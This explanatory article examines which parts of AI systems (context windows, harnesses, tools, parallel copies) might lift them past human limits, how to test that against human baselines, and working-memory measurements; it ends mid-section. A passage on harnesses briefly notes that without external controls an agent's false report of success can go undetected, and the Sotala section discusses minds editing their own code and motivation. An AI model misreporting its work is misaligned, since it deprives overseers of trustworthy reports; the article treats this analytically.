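# Which Components Could Take AI Systems Past Human Intellectual Limits

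## The parts of an AI system and the advantages claimed for them

People can hold only a few items in mind at once, read a small fraction of what others have written, make mistakes in long calculations and follow one line of thought at a time. An AI system is software assembled from parts, some of which appear to avoid some of these limits. For example, a program does not lose its place in a long division, and a data centre can run the same program a thousand times in parallel. A system is superhuman if it is better than a stated human standard, which may be the median adult, the best expert, an expert with tools or a large organisation. Whether such parts make a system superhuman depends on the standard, what the parts are and how they fit together.

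Most general-purpose AI systems in 2026 are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Ordinary software supplies the model's input text and acts on its output.

### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the software. Codex sends the model a longer text, called the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of available tools (a command line, a planner, web search), a note of which folders Codex may write to, the name of the user's current folder, and finally the request.

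A program called a tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable", for example, becomes "un", "believ" and "able". In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) writes the model as a function p_θ from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, the set of all tokens. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the function assigns a probability p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) to every possible next token. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the function again on the longer sequence. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. In ordinary use the weights don't change after training, however many conversations a user has with the model.

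Everything specific to the user and the project therefore has to reach the model as text. Codex resends the whole conversation history with every call.

In Bolin's example, the model first writes out reasoning about the task, then makes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a command (here, the one that prints the README) and its arguments. Codex runs the command, appends the reasoning and the file's contents to the prompt, and calls the model again. Later tokens can then build on the earlier reasoning. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. If the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, Codex appends the complaint to the same prompt.

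That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 of them, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Long windows are no longer limited to the largest models. Muse Ember, Meta's smallest, also has a window of a million tokens, as ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. The model loses whatever the stand-in omits unless a tool fetches it again.

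### What counts as a component

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and Liu gives the usual formula as agent = model + harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) names four necessary parts and argues for each by describing what happens without it. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can't inspect or change anything outside its context window. Without context management, old observations accumulate and obscure the useful ones. Without some control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions, a false report of success can go undetected. With all four parts removed, the system makes one call and returns one answer, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats as the limiting case of an agent.

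*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the system more finely, into eight components. To be included, a component must recur across systems, have its own mechanism or its own way of failing, and plausibly be able to change capability, safety, auditability or cost. Sandboxing (the technical walls around a program) and permissions (what the program may do without asking) count as separate components because a program can delete the wrong files without breaching its sandbox.

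A study of human limits can use a simpler definition of a component, but it must cover both the model and the harness. A component is a part that engineers can add, remove or enlarge while the rest of the system stays the same. A search tool and a longer context window both qualify, but "reasoning ability" does not, because nobody can remove it and examine what is left.

Changing the components around a fixed model can change results a great deal. Gertler and colleagues cite CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, on which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one. They also cite Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. The second comparison deserves less weight than it usually gets, because the test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the other, and the two harnesses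 may not have used the same amount of computing.

The boundary between the model and its tools is less clear than the formula suggests. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the foundation ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction to shorten long histories. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The amount of reasoning made a large difference in the Standard harness, where the lowest score was 17.5%, but very little in the Provider Adapter harness, where the lowest was 96.7%.

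In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) treated retained reasoning as part of the model rather than an aid to it. The same two changes had raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI's models train with their past reasoning in view, so a harness that discards it removes something they normally work with. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reports, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes the comparison between companies fair. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% simply as the model's score. Its technical point still holds, because the same weights produced both the discarded reasoning and the moves. Having scores with and without the two changes is more useful for identifying which component matters than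 having either score alone, but retained reasoning and compaction changed together, so the published totals do not separate their effects.

The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. Gertler and colleagues point out that companies now train models with particular harnesses, and Liu observes that stronger models absorb the simpler parts of a harness, such as step-by-step instructions that a weaker model needed. Liu's comparisons show that it has become hard to say what counts as a "bare" model. In one, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof in algebra, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a proving system built by Liu and collaborators, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. But "alone" there means the company's web interface at its strongest setting, and Liu classes such interfaces as harnesses too.

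### Sotala's inventory of 2012

Lists of machine advantages are older than any of these systems. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) covers all digital minds, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a human brain (an upload). Sotala defines an advantage as anything that might help such a mind achieve its goals better than people do.

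Sotala sorts the advantages into four groups, beginning with hardware. A faster processor would let a mind think more thoughts per second, and even a 10% speedup would give it more than an extra month of thinking each year. Adding parallel processors helps less directly. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). With f at 0.9, a thousand processors make the task just under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still has to run in sequence. He suggests that the extra processors might instead act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision.

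His second group is self-improvement. A mind with access to its own code could replace its algorithms with better ones, design new mental modules, and edit its motivation to remove boredom and fatigue. He has good reason to take the algorithms seriously. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. The modules are more speculative. One example is a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of code as directly as humans see colour.

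The next group of advantages concerns co-operation. It includes copying a whole mind, perfect co-operation among copies that have no self-interest, communication with fewer misunderstandings and higher bandwidth, and the transfer of skills as ready-made modules. The last group covers human handicaps that a digital mind might never have had. People substitute easy questions for hard ones, use their own minds as models for other minds, and hold beliefs because the beliefs are socially useful.

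According to Sotala, extra processing power requires better hardware, copies require enough machines to run on, and most of the other listed advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. Present-day models meet that last condition poorly, because their weights are billions of numbers that no engineer wrote, and changing a model's behaviour usually means training it further. The kind of self-modification Sotala describes has so far been easiest in the harness, which consists of ordinary code and text. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents already write parts of their own harnesses.

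Sotala also responds to Bach's objection that corporations and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would strengthen them without changing anything in kind. He answers that an organisation can add people to do more work in parallel, but cannot make anyone think faster or design new mental modules, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows. This is a good answer on serial speed, but the point about modules compares a real organisation with a hypothetical mind.

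### The Google DeepMind list

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write from Google DeepMind about how AI might develop beyond the human level. They derive the advantages of digital intelligence from one fact, that its full description is available as code. From this follow six entries, chosen because they grow with more computing in ways that a brain cannot match:

- input and output speed: current models can take in several books in seconds;
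- internal processing speed, through faster sequential steps or more of them in parallel;
- working memory capacity and memorisation;
- substrate independence, the ability to move from one computer to another, possibly in mid-run;
- lossless replication, which copies a system's accumulated memory along with its program;
- high-bandwidth sharing of experience, in which systems replay each other's records or, if they are identical copies, pool the corrections that training makes to their weights.

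On the last entry, Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because it may not show what caused what. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that the first entry may be partly a handicap. People can say far less than they think, and Lawrence argues that this narrow channel forces them to compress what they know into deep models and abstractions, which a machine with a wide channel may never need to do. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to pass on human abstractions at least in part. They leave open whether that is enough, and this doubt contributes to the hypothesis of an abstraction barrier, which is that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new basic concepts of their own.

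### Which entries can be tested

Both lists include speed, memory, copying and shared skill or experience. The DeepMind table omits self-improvement because Genewein and colleagues treat it as one of four routes to superintelligence, and it omits human biases because they do not shrink or grow with computing power. Sotala, who wrote before models had been trained on large parts of the internet, hardly mentions memorisation.

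Only some of the shared entries are components. Engineers can lengthen a context window, train a larger model that stores more, allow more reasoning per answer, or run fifty copies instead of one, and then measure the difference. Skills can be transferred in a limited way through the instruction files that Liu describes. One is a page of plain text with instructions for a proving agent to build simpler cases and check whether the conclusion still holds in them, and anyone can copy the page to another agent. This is much more limited than transferring Sotala's mental modules, because the receiving model must already be able to follow the advice.

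Substrate independence and lossless replication are true of any program, including a spreadsheet, so they need no experiment. Experiments are needed to find out whether a thousand copies can solve anything that one copy cannot. New senses, editable motivation and perfect co-operation were predictions in 2012 and largely remain so. Researchers can test a model for human biases, but there is no part they can remove to eliminate them, and a system that learned from human writing could easily have learned them too.

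More surprisingly, neither list has a separate entry for exact calculation, machine-checked proof, document search or automatic testing of many candidate answers, although tools of this kind are now standard parts of a harness. Sotala's specialised modules come closest. The likely reason is that both lists compare a digital mind with a biological one, and people can use such tools too. Any advantage from these tools therefore depends largely on whether the human in the comparison has the same ones.

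The table adds them to the entries that engineers can vary. Pairing a component with a limit means only that the component might remove that limit.

| Human limit | Component that might remove it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Holding only a few items in mind | Longer context window; written notes and compaction | Model; harness |
| Reading and remembering little of what exists | Knowledge stored in the weights; retrieval, which finds documents and places them in the window | Model; harness |
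| Slips in long calculations and proofs | Code execution; a proof assistant, which checks every step of a formal proof | Tools |
| Trying only a few possible answers | Search through many candidates, with an automatic checker to accept or reject them | Model and tools |
| Thinking at a fixed pace, in one place | Faster hardware; copies running in parallel | Hardware; harness |
| Learning slowly and passing skills on slowly | Memory files that persist between tasks; further training of the weights | Harness; model |

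## How to test whether a component lifts a system above people

A component can greatly improve a system that still performs worse than people who have the same component. Before concluding that a longer context window or a search tool takes a system past a human limit, a tester has to decide which people to compare the system with, then check whether the component works as intended, what people could do with it, and whether another part of the system produced the result.

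### Choosing the human standard

The median adult is the easiest standard to measure, since a random sample of adults is enough. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This standard suits limits that everybody shares, such as holding only a few items in mind, but it is a poor guide to specialised work. Most adults cannot interpret a chest X-ray, so a system could do it better than they can and still be useless in a hospital. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd makes a similar point about jobs, since employers hire specialists. He describes a Google DeepMind scale that ranks a system by whether it beats half, 90% or all of the people skilled at a task.

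The best unaided expert is the right standard for claims about mental capacity. A system that holds more in memory than the best human memoriser has passed a human limit in a strict sense. But experts rarely work unaided, and few people care who is better at tasks such as long division without paper.

For anyone deciding whether to hand work to an AI system, the relevant comparison is an expert with ordinary tools and enough time. Such an expert is harder to beat than one without tools or under a tight time limit. The test is also harder to set up, because somebody has to decide which tools are ordinary and how much time is enough.

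A large organisation is the most demanding standard. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. The technology is fixed at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and without a cutoff the experts could in principle pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. An organisation is a fair comparison for a system that runs as thousands of copies, since organisations already overcome some individual limits by dividing up the work. Nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, so it has to rely on what research fields and companies have achieved.

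The choice of human standard can reverse a result. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles from ARC Prize, contains only tasks that people have solved. But on average, only about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a task solved it, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates from this that the average participant solved at most 53%. A system that scores 60% is therefore better than the average participant but worse than the participants taken together.

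### Measuring the component on its own terms

The next step is to find out whether the component does its own job. For a search tool, that means counting how often the right document appears among the results. For code execution, it means checking whether the model's program computes what the question requires, because a program can run without errors and still use the wrong formula.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a working memory task in which the system sees a short list of digits, applies a sequence of operations to it and reports the final list. This tests working memory better than finding one sentence in a long document does, because the system has to keep updating the list it holds in memory.

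Without such a measurement, a poor overall score is hard to interpret. The search tool may have missed the document, or the tool may have found it and the model failed to use it. These faults need different fixes, and only the first is a fault of the component.

### Comparing four cells

Most published comparisons set a model with a component against a person without it. A fair comparison needs four measurements: the model alone, the model with the component, the person alone, and the person with the same component.

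Suppose that a test consists of 100 payroll audits, each with several hundred multiplications. The numbers below are invented.

| Audits correct out of 100 (invented) | Without a spreadsheet | With a spreadsheet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Accountant | 45 | 95 | 50 |

The accountant gets five more audits right than the model when neither has a spreadsheet, and still gets five more right when both do. The spreadsheet more than doubles the model's score, and the model with a spreadsheet gets twice as many audits right as the accountant without one, because the spreadsheet removes a limit on calculation for whoever uses it.

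Write M₀ and M₁ for the model's scores without and with the component, and P₀ and P₁ for the person's. The component's extra benefit to the model is

D = (M₁ − M₀) − (P₁ − P₀),

which here is 50 − 50 = 0. The component has lifted the system above people if M₁ is greater than P₁ although M₀ was not greater than P₀. If M₀ was already greater, the model was ahead without the component, which can only have widened the lead.

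In another invented case, a model and a historian each get a searchable archive of 100,000 pages and one day to answer questions about it. The model's score rises from 20 to 80, while the historian's rises only from 25 to 45 because she can read just a few hundred pages in that time. D is now 40, and the model has passed the historian. If she could reach 79 given a month, the model's advantage over one day would still be real, but it would reflect reading speed. The human standard therefore has to include the time allowed.

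Some components, such as copying, have no exact human counterpart. A team of fifty accountants is a reasonable substitute for fifty copies of one accountant, but using a team changes the standard from an individual to an organisation. The test must also be hard enough that neither side gets close to full marks. If both sides score 99 out of 100 with the component, the questions were too easy to separate them.

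### When one component hides the lack of another

A system may appear to have an ability because another component makes up for its absence. For example, an assistant may answer a question about last Tuesday's conversation without having stored any of it, because the software put the whole conversation back in its context window. The difference shows when the record grows too long for the window or somebody deletes it.

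The usual way to check is an ablation, in which the tester removes one component, keeps everything else the same and measures how much worse the system performs. If two components can each do the same job, such as written notes and a saved transcript, removing either one may not hurt performance, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A full check of two components takes four runs: with neither, with each one alone, and with both. An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance, because a model that has trained with the component may do worse without it than a model that never had it.

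Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately, so that a strong ability cannot compensate for a weak one. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They give each ability a weight of 10% and adapt tests for people to AI systems. A score of 100% means the system matches a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

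| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The separate scores are more useful here than the total, which more than doubled while the long-term storage score stayed at zero. That score did not change because neither model's weights change in use. However, the separate scores measure abilities rather than components. A working memory score of 4 combines text, sound, images and video, and it does not identify which part of the system an engineer should enlarge.

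The scale also cannot measure superhuman ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend it to. A system earns points for tasks that well-educated people can typically do, so one that can do them all gets the maximum score. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not score higher there, even though OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem.

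Speed is an even clearer case, with ten tasks ranging from reading and arithmetic to reaction time and moving a pointer. A system that reads a book in seconds gets the same reading score as one that only matches a person's speed, and its extra reading speed cannot make up for slow reactions. Newer scores on this scale would therefore show whether a system's weaknesses had disappeared, but not how far its strengths had grown. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

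### ARC-AGI-3 with and without context management

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are a real example with published human data. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few moves available, and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who played in a San Francisco test centre, with one attempt at each game.

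ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers completed each one. On the 25 public games, the published table adds up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts (42%), so most attempts failed.

The score measures how economically a player learns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it level by level. Let h be the median number of moves among the people who completed a level (the higher of the two middle values when their number is even), and let a be the number the AI system used. The level score is

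S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A system that needs 20 moves where the median person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games, with a maximum of 100%.

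The human standard in this formula is therefore the median successful first-time player, who is better than the median adult. On the hardest levels, this standard depends on very few people. Only two of twelve testers finished the public game sp80, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level, which carries the most weight. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its better settings.

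In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which retains its reasoning and uses compaction, on 55 games that ARC Prize has not published. Its runs with different amounts of reasoning make the results a partial ablation. Raising the reasoning setting from "none" to the maximum increased the score from 35.2% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 98.6% in the adapter, where it had little room to rise. If "none" really switches hidden reasoning off, the adapter had hardly any of it to keep, and most of the 61-point gap between the harnesses at that setting must come from how they handle the history. This evidence is suggestive at best. The "low" setting scored only 17.5% in the Standard harness, well below "none", and ARC Prize does only one run at each setting, so nobody knows how much the scores vary by chance.

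Still, the harness's effect is too large to dismiss, and it also appears in other models. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that a harness from researchers at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but that the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The Duke harness was one of several that researchers had built after studying three public games, so some of the improvement may be due to the people who designed it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

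Press reports soon compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol is still very large, but 37 points of the reported gap depend on the adapter rather than on Astra's weights alone.

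None of this compares the system with people who had similar help. The two harness scores fill the two model cells, but the human testers fill only the cell for people without aids. ARC Prize notes that the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In a short game, retained reasoning arguably needs no human counterpart, because people remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In a long game, a player with a notebook would be a better match for a model that can consult a written record, but ARC Prize has not tested such players.

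The human data support the narrower claim that, on these games, Astra with the adapter and maximum reasoning used fewer moves than the median successful tester. It used fewer moves than this human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

Moves are the only resource the score counts. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing a point. The human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly and none to save moves. Many probably pressed a key to see what would happen when they could have worked it out. To show that Astra is better than people at learning new rules, a tester would have to tell the players that moves count against their score, give them paper and more time, and compare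 Astra with the best of them.

The score itself could not show such an advantage, because the cap gives the same score to a system that needs half as many moves as the baseline and one that needs a third. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that this prevents the measurement of superhuman performance and calls the whole scoring method close to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The objection to the cap is correct, but the accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize explains its rules and publishes move counts that show the differences hidden by the cap.

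### Capacity, leaked questions and cost

Even a test with all four cells can go wrong if it treats a component's advertised size as the amount the system can use. A million-token window tells us how much text the model accepts, but OpenAI observes that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness of July let the history grow to 175,000 characters and then deleted the oldest messages, so GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of each game with a nearly full window and lost its early discoveries. Compaction and retained reasoning nearly tripled its score and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

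A model may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, in training. ARC Prize's technical paper gives an example from the earlier grid puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. The model's instructions mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test, so it had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material.

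Keeping the test questions secret only partly solves this problem. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. The model's apparent reasoning about a new problem may then be the result of practice on very similar ones.

ARC Prize bars companies from retaining the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games but accepts that some may leak over time. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and unpublished games. That check depends on knowing which set is harder. ARC Prize's April technical paper describes the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the unpublished set used for Astra. So a model that scores higher on the unpublished games may have seen them, or those games may just be easier.

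Unequal time and cost are easier to detect if they are reported. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and they spent roughly ten minutes on each. A comparison that ignores money favours the system, though people benefit if it leaves out the years they spent growing up and going to school.

Comparing costs can also rule out greater spending as the reason for a better score. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model in two harnesses on the public games. One scored 20.54% for $774, and the other scored 8.25% for $5,674.

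## Working memory and how much of it a system can use

Working memory is the ability to hold, update and combine information during a task. Someone who multiplies 47 by 6 without paper has to remember 240 while working out 42, and then add the two. A language model works from the text in its context window, but it can have a whole text available there and still fail to combine the parts that matter. Lengthening the window may do little to fix this, even though a longer window resembles a larger working memory.

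### The human limit

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) treats that number as a rough estimate and puts the real limit at three to five chunks, averaging about four. A chunk is a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person is holding in mind. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve separate letters are too many for most people, but a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

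People tend to recall about seven items when they can group them or rehearse them silently. To measure the limit itself, an experimenter has to prevent both, for example by showing too many items at once or by making people repeat a single word during the display. Cowan finds that estimates from many such procedures are close to four. He also lists seven rival views, including that short-term memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items, and that different kinds of material have separate limits.

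Experts can hold far more than this in their own field. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts store new information in long-term memory unusually quickly and keep in working memory only the cues for recalling it. *Memorization and recall of very long lists* (2012) uses their theory to explain how the memory expert Chao Lu learned lists of 300 digits by turning them into stories. When the experimenters made his stories easier to confuse, he changed how he encoded the digits to reduce the confusion. Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits other experts, such as chess players.

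The limit of four therefore applies to unrelated items that a person has just encountered and cannot regroup. Four chunks and 300 digits are both human results, so anyone who claims that a system has passed the human limit should say which result they are using as the standard.

### How attention works

Language models bring information from earlier tokens to the current one through a mechanism called attention. At every position, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query and a key, which serve for matching, and a value, which carries content. Let qₜ be the query at the current position t, let kⱼ and vⱼ be the key and value at position j, and let d be the length of a key. The model first gives each position up to t a score,

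sⱼ = (qₜ · kⱼ)/√d,

which is high when query and key match. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ),

and then takes the weighted average of the values,

oₜ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. A model does this in parallel in many units called attention heads and repeats it over many layers, so later layers can combine the information that earlier ones retrieved.

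The formula suggests that similar items are a more serious problem than long texts. One position needs a score of ln n to keep half the weight against n other positions with scores of 0. That is 6.9 for a thousand others and 13.8 for a million, so the required score only doubles when the text becomes a thousand times longer. But if ten other positions match the query as well as the right one does, the right one gets at most an eleventh of the weight, even in a short text.

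Longer texts cost more money to process. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares this store, the KV cache, to a processor's cache. Even with the cache, the model has to compare each new token with every earlier one, so the attention work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. The total for n tokens grows as n(n + 1)/2, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much attention work.

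*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the length of the context window affects the cost of generating text on rented graphics processors. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The increase is smaller than sixteenfold because much of the work of producing each token does not depend on the length of the text. Users rarely notice the higher cost because companies usually quote one price per token.

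### A million tokens and four chunks

Most leading models now accept about a million tokens, which is more than the roughly 753,000 that Belcak and colleagues estimate for *War and Peace*. Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models, lists a million-token window for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the same window. Belcak and colleagues list 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and a million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2, but only 256,000 for Kimi K2.6.

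A model's window of a million tokens can't be directly compared with the roughly four chunks a person holds in working memory, because a token is often less than a word, whereas a chunk can be a familiar melody or a whole chess position. The words on a page someone is looking at also don't count as part of that person's working memory, and in that respect the window is closer to a page that stays open in front of the model. The more important measure is how much of the text in the window the model can use at once. Researchers have measured this in at least three ways: asking a model to find one fact in a long text, keep track of many pairings at the same time, and report the latest value of something that keeps changing.

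### Finding a planted fact

A common long-context test is the needle in a haystack. The tester inserts one sentence into a long, unrelated text and asks the model for the fact it contains. A harder version, MRCR, adds near-duplicates. In its eight-needle form, a long conversation contains the same request eight times, such as for a poem on a given subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one.

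Late in 2025, this test showed a large gap between advertised and usable context windows. R&D World reports that Google's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives scores at a million tokens of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

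The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's continuing problems. That seems fair for finding passages, although OpenAI both wrote and ran the test, MRCR. But the correct answer in MRCR is a single passage, so a model can get full marks without combining the contents of two passages.

### Holding many bindings

Binding means keeping track of which value belongs to which item, such as which task belongs to which colleague. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests this with a prompt that lists K name-task pairs, adds distracting text and then asks for one listed person's task. Guessing among all the possible tasks would be right 4% of the time.

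Their measure of capacity, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's score with a single pair to the level of guessing. In models of up to 3 billion parameters (another word for weights), it followed

K₅₀ = c·N^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model thus multiplies its capacity by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.6. The fit rests on eleven models from four families, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity might grow a little faster than size or considerably more slowly.

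In a cruder test of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity rose less regularly with size. In the Pythia family, it was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs at five sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 to 10 and then to 24, the test's maximum, before falling to 16 in the largest model. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer ones. Training evidently matters as well as size, although the more precise test, which included only three newer models, found no separate effect of training method.

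K₅₀ is also a generous measure, because a model at its K₅₀ gets about half the questions wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the decline with a curve that can be written as

r(K) = 1/(1 + (K/K₅₀)^β),

where r is the share of above-chance recall that remains and β, which ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8, sets how steeply it falls. Take an invented model with K₅₀ = 45 and β = 1. It keeps 90% of its recall only up to five pairs, since 1/(1 + 5/45) = 0.9. A capacity of 45 on this scale is therefore no evidence that a model holds eleven times as much as a person with a limit of four.

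The pairs in the test also stay the same once the model has read them, whereas in ordinary work they change all the time, such as when a colleague hands a task to somebody else.

### Old values that get in the way

Wang and Sun (2025) tested such changes in *Unable to Forget*. Their prompt interleaves updates to several categories. The category "visual art", for example, might take the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" in between. At the end, the model has to give the latest value in each category. The main experiment used 46 categories, with 3 to 400 updates to each.

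Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 100 reduced it about as much as going from 3 to 30. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. This is interference, the loss of accuracy that occurs when similar or outdated items compete with the one needed. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the prompt length constant and varied only the number of competing values, so longer prompts were not the reason. Larger models were less affected, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the older values barely helped.

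The abstract's description of accuracy declining "toward zero" is too pessimistic for the largest models in the study, which were still fairly accurate at 400 updates. Nearly all of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero by then. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it relies on earlier experiments by other psychologists, in which participants did not have to follow 46 categories through 400 changes each. In those experiments, human recall stopped getting worse after a certain amount of interference, and Wang and Sun suggest that people actively separate outdated values from their cues.

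### What goes wrong inside the model

Such errors may occur because attention lands on the wrong item, or because it lands on the right one but traces of similar items distort the answer. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) used the N-back task to test which explanation was right. In this task, a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Cowan excludes the task from his estimates of human capacity because people have to keep updating the list as well as holding it, but this makes it more relevant to a study of usable working memory.

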